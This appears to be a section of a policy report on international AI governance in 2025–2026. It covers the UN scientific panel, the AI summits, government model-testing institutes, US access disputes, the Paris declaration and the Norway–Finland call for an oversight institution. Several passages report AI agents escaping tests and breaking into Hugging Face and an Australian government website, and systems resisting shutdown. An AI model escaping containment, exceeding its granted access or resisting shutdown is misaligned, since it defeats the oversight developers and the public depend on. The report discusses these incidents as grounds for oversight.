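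The panel's funding is uncertain, though American opposition is not the obvious cause, since the funding terms were written in June 2025, eight months before the vote. The resolution sets no budget or staff numbers. It directs the Secretary-General to provide support from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, which the UN must make public. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, and the panel met in Madrid in April 2026. Bengio told the Assembly that the meeting had been vital to finishing the report on time and asked states to keep paying for such meetings. A panel that depends on donations to meet may be unable to do so if donors lose interest, and money from AI companies would raise doubts about its independence even if the UN disclosed every payment.

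Access to developers' data is a larger problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. Participants complained that outsiders see little of how leading developers manage risks internally beyond what the companies choose to publish. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but the panel has no comparable arrangement.

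American support might have helped the panel negotiate access to AI developers' records. CSIS argued in 2025 that Washington's rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, since the leading holder of the technology was missing. But even a supportive American government would have had to persuade its companies or pass a law, because a General Assembly resolution cannot compel a private developer to open its records.

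### The first report and the first Dialogue

The panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first deadline. Bengio and his co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that members had split into seven groups, on subjects from AI science to human rights and child safety, and that most attended two or three meetings a week. They sought consensus, but no member had a veto. Before publication, any member could refuse to endorse the text and have the disagreement recorded in the report, but nobody did. Ressa admitted that consensus had pushed the wording towards the centre, and told governments to treat the result as "the floor of our concern".

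The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, evidence of violations is accumulating, and some systems have resisted attempts to shut them down. Tanner and colleagues highlight the finding that the length of software task that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. They also highlight the finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15 per cent.

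The panel also described a difficulty with its own method, which is that studies of AI's effects take months or years while companies release new systems much faster, so governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Thematic briefs are meant to shorten the delay. The first, in September 2026, dealt with AI agents. The topics Ressa listed for briefs in June included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not agents, which suggests that the panel is using its freedom to choose topics. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

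The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computing power, skills and data. Most other groups put safety first. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several specialists saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the debate abstract and the way forward unclear.

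### Weak from birth, or modest enough to survive

The panel was arguably too weak from the start to matter much. Negotiators dropped early warnings and original research from its mandate, left it dependent on what others publish, and gave it no assured budget. CSIS called the resolution a compromise on the "minimum common denominator". In February 2026 the United Kingdom asked panel members to publish their procedures, and in June it was still asking whether they would publish their methods.

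The losses look smaller when compared with the Compact, which had asked only for assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The February paper went further, but it was a collection of ideas. Although the panel's mandate no longer mentions capabilities, one of its seven groups studies advances in AI science, and the report discusses how quickly capabilities are growing. By the test set out earlier, the narrower mandate counts as compromise rather than dilution, because the panel can still review the research and has done so.

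On the other reading, the panel survived because its mandate was modest. Bengio defends the bar on prescribing policy on these grounds, and told the Assembly that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Governments' statements at the same meeting gave his argument some support. The Group of 77 and China asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", while India, which had endorsed the group's statement, warned against policy prescription and called for strict adherence to the mandate. Russia insisted that the work stay out of military matters. A panel that recommended policy could have lost some of the governments that voted for it.

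The February vote weakens this argument, though. Only two countries voted against, so a somewhat stronger panel might well have won a majority too. Keeping the panel modest also didn't win over the United States, which let the resolution pass but then opposed the panel when it was about to start work.

The panel's lack of an assured budget is harder to justify than some of its other limits. It makes the panel's work more difficult, and no state has publicly argued that an assured budget would make the panel less independent or less scientific. The bar on prescribing policy and the exclusion of military AI addressed objections that large states still raise. The panel probably could not have won a right to developers' data, which even the February paper did not propose.

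The Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's members hold their seats until February 2029, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Opponents might therefore find the Dialogue an easier target. If the Dialogue lapsed, the panel could still publish, but it would lose the forum in which governments are supposed to discuss how to respond to its findings.

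## The AI summits and joint government testing of models

The UN panel can only assess research that others have published. Governments that want first-hand evidence about a new model have to test it themselves, and most of their testing arrangements grew out of the international AI summits. The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on frontier AI. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi covered many other subjects, while the AI safety institutes took over the testing. In 2026 the institutes' main difficulty was getting access to models, because both the developers and the American government could decide whether foreign testers saw a model before its release.

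### What governments agreed at the four summits

None of the four summit declarations is legally binding. At Bletchley Park, leaders from 28 countries and the EU agreed to build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks and to cooperate on research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023). They also stressed the need to test models against critical risks to national security and society. The Logic reported that they would introduce risk-based policies, including transparency and testing, and set up a scientific network, though they gave no details of the network. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called for a global panel of experts to report on the state of the science. His proposal became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired before he joined the UN panel.

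The Seoul summit of May 2024 was the most specific of the four. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and intended to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies separately made voluntary safety promises.

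The French summit, in February 2025, produced no thresholds. Its final statement, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), has six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, energy use and the avoidance of market concentration. Safety appears in one of them, in a list of adjectives that also includes "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", according to Digital Watch's version of the statement.

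| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Risk | Testing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | Developers have a strong responsibility to test, and governments should build their own expertise | Research network, scientific report, further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement | Severe risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | Proposals for risk thresholds before the French summit |
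| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries at first, including China and India | Safety is one aim among many | No new promise | Projects on energy, jobs and public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Security is one part of a programme about access and development | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | Voluntary initiatives |

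The missing thresholds are the clearest loss, because ministers had set themselves the task and a deadline. The published texts don't show who dropped the task. The host of a summit largely decides its agenda, and France and India both wanted to discuss more than frontier risk. Many of the countries that joined after Bletchley also had good reason to care more about access to AI than about the dangers of models that only a few companies could build. Governments expressed the same preference in the UN consultations on the Dialogue. The change in programme therefore looks more like a change of purpose than dilution by any one participant, although it left no summit working on limits for frontier models.

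### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The two governments objected to the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. The American position is known from a speech by Vice President J. D. Vance rather than a formal explanation. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* adds that he wanted rules that encourage the technology and opposed ideological interference that might restrict free speech. He also offered partnership to the governments present but made clear that the United States intended to keep its lead.

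A British government spokesman said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), which quotes him, suggests that Britain may have cared more about its relationship with Washington than about defects in the text.

The reason Britain gave fits the statement, which contains very little about security. It also fits Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute the same week. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, which would have led to the same decision. Vance's warning fits less well, because the statement required no government to regulate anything. The warning is easier to understand as a refusal to endorse the direction of the summits, and perhaps their language about inclusion and market concentration.

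The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Britain and China, according to the list India published with the text on 21 February 2026. Early reports had suggested that Washington would stay out of this declaration too. American policy had not changed much. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it relied on voluntary measures, many of them led by industry.

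### The network of institutes and its new name

Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, and the United States formally established one in February 2024. That April, the two governments agreed to develop tests together. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The American institute planned to work with the British one on safety feedback for both companies. The companies' agreements were not legally binding, so either company could withdraw.

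The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They wanted to coordinate research, develop common ways of testing models and interpreting the results, and help countries with less expertise. The network has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

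Joint tests address the problem that two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because they worded the instructions differently, allowed more attempts or marked the answers by another standard. To rely on one another's results, governments need to know how much of a difference comes from the model and how much from the method. In the first exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already made freely available. Later exercises covered how models perform in different languages and how AI agents behave. Testing a freely available model can improve the methods, but it doesn't show whether a developer will hand over an unreleased one.

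Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for national security risks, but the Commerce Department also told it to assess foreign rivals' systems and guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

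The British institute's work covered a narrower subject, but it kept testing models. It is still the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Testing also continued in the United States, where the voluntary scheme of June 2026 gave the government a way to get early access to models. The American institute's purpose changed more than the British institute's did, because it now had to promote American companies' interests abroad as well as examine their models. The network's new name accurately describes a technical body that compares methods. The word "safety" in the old name had implied that governments might act together on the results, although the founding members never gave the network authority to do that.

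### Two disputes over access in 2026

In the second week of June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, the administration cited an unspecified national security concern. The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. To comply, Anthropic suspended access for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell Americans from everyone else.

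Mythos can find flaws in software, which makes it useful for both defending and attacking computer systems, so a government could have a genuine security reason to restrict it. As written, the order applied to all foreigners, including allied governments, such as Britain's, and their testers. But without a stated reason, nobody outside the administration could judge whether such a broad ban was necessary.

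The order alarmed American allies because it showed how quickly they could lose a service they had begun to depend on. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it showed the need to "build out and diversify". The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that G7 leaders, meeting in the French resort of Évian from 15 to 17 June, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American commercial interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He expected progress on broadening access within weeks.

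The second dispute directly affected government testing. In late September 2026, the White House asked large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving Britain's institute their new models before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on reports in The Telegraph and Politico, attributes the request to the administration's view that the United States should check American companies' systems first. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

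The companies reportedly did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes a request, but Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said the administration told the companies to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. The difference mattered little to the British testers, because they had no legal right to the models and a company that depends on its government's goodwill has a strong reason to comply with even an informal request.

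The stated reason justifies letting the United States test models first, but it does not justify excluding Britain. Testing in sequence could still leave Britain's institute with no time before release, if American testers used all 30 days that the voluntary scheme allows them and the developer released the model the next day. The US government could have addressed its concern by letting both institutes test at once, or by asking developers to set aside a few days for the British.

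The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that a country that depends on another's technology has to be realistic about whether any such result is permanent.

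Britain got its access back after only about two weeks. But Britain has an unusually close relationship with Washington and an institute whose expertise developers value. A smaller member of the network would have less to bargain with, so it could expect less from joint testing. The United States had also reduced what a foreign testing body could learn, and it did not need to object in any negotiation or change the body's mandate to do so.

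### France's proposal for a G7 testing group

As G7 president in 2026, France tried to make cooperation on testing less dependent on such deals. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted the seven governments to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that she had sought commitments at two ministerial meetings, in September and October, but failed to get them. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) summarises Politico Europe's report of her account.

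According to Le Hénanff, the United States wanted to follow its own approach and was not ready to join the other six in a statement. It asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an American body that brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe release of models.

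The G7 has no charter and does not vote, so a joint statement needs the agreement of all seven governments. After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, France instead issued a presidency summary, for which the host alone is responsible. It mentioned considering closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing incident data and creating a separate high-level group. Nobody had to act on it, and the other governments could regard it as France's account of the discussion.

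By this report's definitions, the American refusal was obstruction, since it kept the group from starting work as a G7 body. It may also have been a principled disagreement. A government that objects to the group as bureaucracy opposes its existence, so it has no reason to negotiate over details. The negotiators could, however, have addressed the complaint about vagueness by defining the group's tasks more precisely. Without the French draft, an outsider can't tell whether that complaint was fair. The request to wait would be reasonable if the American assessment had a date and bore on the group's design, but the published account gives neither its date nor its subject.

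American policy suggests that the administration did not object to everything the group was meant to do. On 9 October, less than two weeks before the ministers met, Trump's task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Two days later, Britain was reported to be regaining early access. The administration was thus willing to collect incident reports itself and to let a chosen ally test American models, whereas the G7 group would have given six other governments a regular claim to the same information. This is consistent with a preference for arrangements that Washington controls and can change, though no official has said so.

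The other six G7 countries could have gone ahead without the United States, but they would have struggled to get the most important models and incident reports, because most leading developers are American. Le Hénanff said that France would continue its work in Europe through INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and safety, and Inria, its public research institute for digital science. She plans to return to the G7 talks in December.

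### The Paris declaration of November 2026

France pursued much of the same programme outside the G7 less than three weeks after the ministers' meeting. On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as the basis for cooperation among governments, researchers and developers.

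The governments' websites list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Leaders of all three took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which may explain the longer list. Alternatively, the three may have signed later, since the Canadian page describes the list as open and changing. Both versions name Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and the Canadian one also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

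The United States did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration therefore covers two of the leading American developers but not their government, and no Chinese developers.

The main promises come with conditions that affect how much they require:

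| Promise | Condition or gap |
|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models | No deadline and no body to write it |
| They will publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings, with no rule on who decides what is sensitive |
| Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements |
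| Developers will build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Signatories will ensure compliance with rigorous safety standards | The standards are those that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Signatories will strengthen incident reporting | They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
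| Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds and raise concerns about systemic risks |

The shutdown promise is the firmest, and it covers models still inside the company as well as products on sale. But a company cannot shut down copies of a model that outsiders have downloaded and run on their own machines, which matters because some signatories publish such models. The signatories acknowledged the related danger that users may remove a model's safeguards, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open development.

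The promise to support outside testing is weaker than it appears. A developer that already lets an institute examine its models can continue as before, and one that allows very little testing can argue that allowing more would be inconsistent with existing arrangements. Like the compromise in the Council of Europe's treaty, the promise on safety standards depends on what each state has decided to require, so it requires nothing where national authorities have set no standard.

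Nothing in the declaration is legally binding. The Dutch copy, on Government.nl, contains no penalty, timetable or date for a follow-up meeting, and it creates no new institution. It gives the network of institutes no specific task and only recognises that existing networks "can play" a role in making results comparable. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. None of the specific commitments in the Dutch copy provides for verification.

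CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, supported its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. He told Global News that this was "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The signatories set no shared limit on risk, so the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul were still missing two and a half years later.

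The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. The declaration refers to safety promises that companies had already made in Seoul, but governments and developers have now signed the same text, which sets duties for both. If the signatories publish their findings in one format, the UN panel and states without their own testers would have better evidence and would not need American consent to read it.

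In October, France proposed a group to test models and exchange incident data, but in November the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. American opposition cannot fully explain the weaker wording, since the United States did not sign. Some signatories had their own reasons for caution. Developers have secrets to protect, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report says Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which also works by consensus.

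## The 2026 call for an international oversight institution, and its rivals

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris declaration, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* as heads of state arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. They asked for an international institution for frontier AI, which the declaration did not create. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins by their own models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

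### What the leaders asked for

The text is about a page long. It makes three requests, each to a different group.

| Addressed to | Request | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks | Who makes the tests mandatory, and who decides which evaluators qualify |
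| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinated standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Which incidents are serious, who receives the reports, and who pays for the expertise |
| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds | The institution's powers, members, budget, decision rule and thresholds, and any deadline |

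The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can drop a test it has imposed on itself. Only a law or treaty could make testing compulsory, and the leaders do not directly ask for either.

UN members could satisfy the third request by holding talks and deciding against an institution. Even if they created one, "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors into data centres. If a new model crossed a threshold, for example by being able to break into power grids, the institution would bring governments together to discuss it, but nothing in the text would require the developer to delay the release. The Norwegian prime minister's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors, suggests that he may want more than the text requests.

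The call is an opening text, and no stronger earlier draft is known, so its cautious wording doesn't make it a diluted proposal. The word "explore" let leaders sign who agreed about the danger but had not agreed on a design. It also means that two endorsers could later support very different institutions and both claim to be carrying out the call. In November, Guterres supplied one element the call lacked when he asked states to agree on a framework within a year.

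Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch would rather enforce existing law than negotiate a worldwide agreement. He thinks the leaders misjudged the problem, and that governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He told cash.ch that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. A government can do both, prosecuting a break-in today while it negotiates about testing. But prosecution usually follows harm, whereas under the call's proposal, outsiders would examine a model before anyone deploys it.

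### Who endorsed the call

The copy of the call that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two are Finland's president and prime minister. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

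France was not among the early endorsers. Stanciuc lists it among the absent AI powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India, and Hindustan Times also found no French signature. Other leaders can still endorse the call.

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave the most practical reason for joining. He wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that supporters still have to find ways to involve more countries. Most endorsers have no leading developer to regulate, although the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against foreign companies that sell in Europe. An institution limited to the endorsers could write standards and compare incident reports, but it would need American and Chinese cooperation to examine most frontier models before release.

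Governments that stayed out of the call did not obstruct it, because the endorsers could publish it without their consent. Staying out also did not commit them to a position on a future institution. Britain had its own plan, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The American and Chinese positions became clearer two days later in the Security Council.

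### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its Council presidency in September to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had chaired the 2024 meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France's meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

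The Council's job is to maintain international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes. A European diplomat also told Reuters before the meeting that algorithms interacting with one another might one day start a war (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*). Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, called for an international framework to regulate AI, so France's absence from the Norwegian and Finnish list doesn't indicate opposition to international rules.

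Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and that AI would be central to Britain's G20 year (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Britain's emphasis had changed since a year earlier, when its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. A country can largely build resilience by itself, but the agreement Burnham wants needs partners, and in the G20 any member could block it by objecting.

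China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said the world should give equal importance to development and security. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. According to RTTNews's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026), he warned that rival technology blocs would fragment technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would endanger global security. He wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

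Fu's complaint about monopoly coincides with China's commercial interest as the challenger, but that does not make it wrong, and many governments without a large AI industry share it. China's absence from the call is harder to reconcile with its support for the UN. China Daily's *Envoy* (2026) reported that in April 2026 another Chinese envoy, Li Song, had described the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and the call's third request is addressed to UN members. China may have disliked the emphasis on verification and thresholds, which would affect its developers sooner than those of most endorsers, or it may have preferred its own initiative.

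Russia objected to the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominated the Council and might use it to impose an approach that served their own interests, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be heard. He wanted specialised UN bodies to deal with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and he thought discussing AI only as a source of risk was counterproductive. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that Russia does not oppose multilateral talks in principle, including on military AI, provided that they are between states, include everyone and proceed by consensus. Russia also wants fair access to AI for all countries.

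Repkin was right that the Council represents those regions poorly. But his conditions would let Russia, like every other participant, block an agreement. They would also leave only a secondary role for the companies and independent scientists who supply much of the evidence about frontier models. Russia has acknowledged the danger of uncontrolled development. According to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*, another of its diplomats, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council in September 2025 that an AI race could threaten humanity as the arms race had.

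The meeting was a briefing, so governments did not have to vote. Creating an oversight institution through the Council would also be difficult, because the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions.

### The American case, and the replies to it

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has said in three speeches that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He spoke to the Council in September 2025 and September 2026, and at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Biden administration had been willing to negotiate an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, so this is one administration's policy rather than a fixed American view.

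Kratsios's central argument is about democracy. In his 2026 speech, reported by Anews, he said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." Voters can remove a legislature that regulates AI badly, but not the officials of an international agency, whose rules may be a compromise with governments that do not hold free elections. An agency's mistake would also apply everywhere, whereas countries with separate rules can learn from one another's mistakes.

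The argument is weaker for people outside the United States. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australians cannot vote for the Congress that decides how OpenAI must test its agents, but an international institution in which Australia had a seat would give them some influence over those rules. A treaty would not necessarily bypass American voters either, since it would bind the United States only if the country's own constitutional bodies accepted it.

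The appeal to sovereignty is closely related. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that in 2025 the US government did not consider the UN the right place to manage AI and wanted each country to keep control of its own policy. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which defends the US speech setting out this position, says more bluntly that there was no way the UN would dictate American AI policy. A government that sets its own rules can change them quickly when the technology changes, without waiting for more than a hundred others to agree.

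Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* replies that sovereignty does not protect a country from disasters that begin elsewhere. Strict American rules would not stop someone abroad from using a foreign model to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic would reach the United States. The administration accepts part of this point. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was talking with allies about joint responses to some security threats. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about permanent institutions and binding rules, and less about whether governments should cooperate at all.

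Kratsios also doubts that most governments are ready to make rules. He told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that the UN should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. Few governments can test a frontier model today, and a state that cannot judge the evidence may vote for a useless or harmful rule. But that is a reason to build expertise before writing rules. The second request in the September call would give every region access to expertise and evaluation, which is close to what Kratsios recommends. In February, his government had voted against appointing the UN scientific panel, which is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI.

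In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control", Space Daily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. An international agency might keep using tests that no longer fit the newest models, or delay a useful medical system while its members argued about procedure. Once established, it might also look for more work. Kratsios expressed this last concern in September, when he said that international dialogue must not "drift" towards global governance. This concern explains why his government may object even to an exploratory step.

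The agency's design would determine how serious these problems are. The call's supporters have not proposed a design, so they cannot yet show that the agency would be small or quick. A government with these concerns could join the talks and ask for a narrow mandate, a fixed budget and an end date that only a new vote could extend. The United States is refusing to take part, which avoids the risk that the talks lead to a regulator but gives up its chance to shape one.

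The last argument is that limits on AI could weaken the United States' lead over China. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A limit on the most capable models constrains the leading country most, because its developers reach the limit first. If inspectors could not detect cheating, a country that obeyed, possibly a democracy, might fall behind one that cheated.

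Bengio answered part of this in the Council in September 2025, a year before he spoke there as co-chair of the UN panel. He said that because countries may not trust each other, agreements must be verifiable, which would require technical advances in software and hardware like those made for nuclear agreements (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). Nonzero adds that a race is dangerous even for the leader, because as the leader approaches a decisive advantage, the country in second place has more reason to sabotage the leader's programme, possibly by force.

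Neither reply shows that the United States could safely accept limits now. Bengio described verification technology as work in progress, and the danger of sabotage doesn't guarantee that an agreement would hold. The concern about the lead is therefore the hardest American argument to answer when a treaty would cap development. It is a much weaker argument against shared incident reporting, which need not slow a developer down and which the United States was discussing with China that week.

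### A narrower proposal from scientists

In October about 400 scientists proposed an international body with the more limited job of setting standards for containment and keeping records of incidents. Containment means keeping an AI system inside the environment its developer has chosen for it, for example by cutting a test machine off from the internet.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the two tasks belong together. Investigators who understand how agents escaped from one company's test can help other companies close the same gap. Without a shared record, each developer may have to discover the gap separately. Containment standards would also cover work inside a company before release, most of which the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out.

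The body would need an agreed definition of an incident before it could compare countries' records. If agents in two countries each left their test environment, connected to a stranger's server and were shut down before copying any files, one country might record a serious incident because containment failed, while the other might ignore it because nobody suffered a loss. The second country would then appear safer. Bengio asked the Council in September for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

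A body of this kind would avoid much of the American case against international oversight, because it would not have to cap computing power or approve each model, and governments could adopt its standards through their own laws. But it would still need developers to admit their failures, and they might fear prosecution, embarrassment or the loss of trade secrets. How much they disclosed would therefore depend largely on the rules about who may see a report. A government concerned about security could also object that a detailed account of a model's escape would teach others how to repeat it.

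### China's organisation and America's partners

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025. It is a potential rival to the institution Norway and Finland want because governments could commit their staff and political support to it instead. Whether the two would compete in practice depends on the work members give the Chinese-proposed organization.

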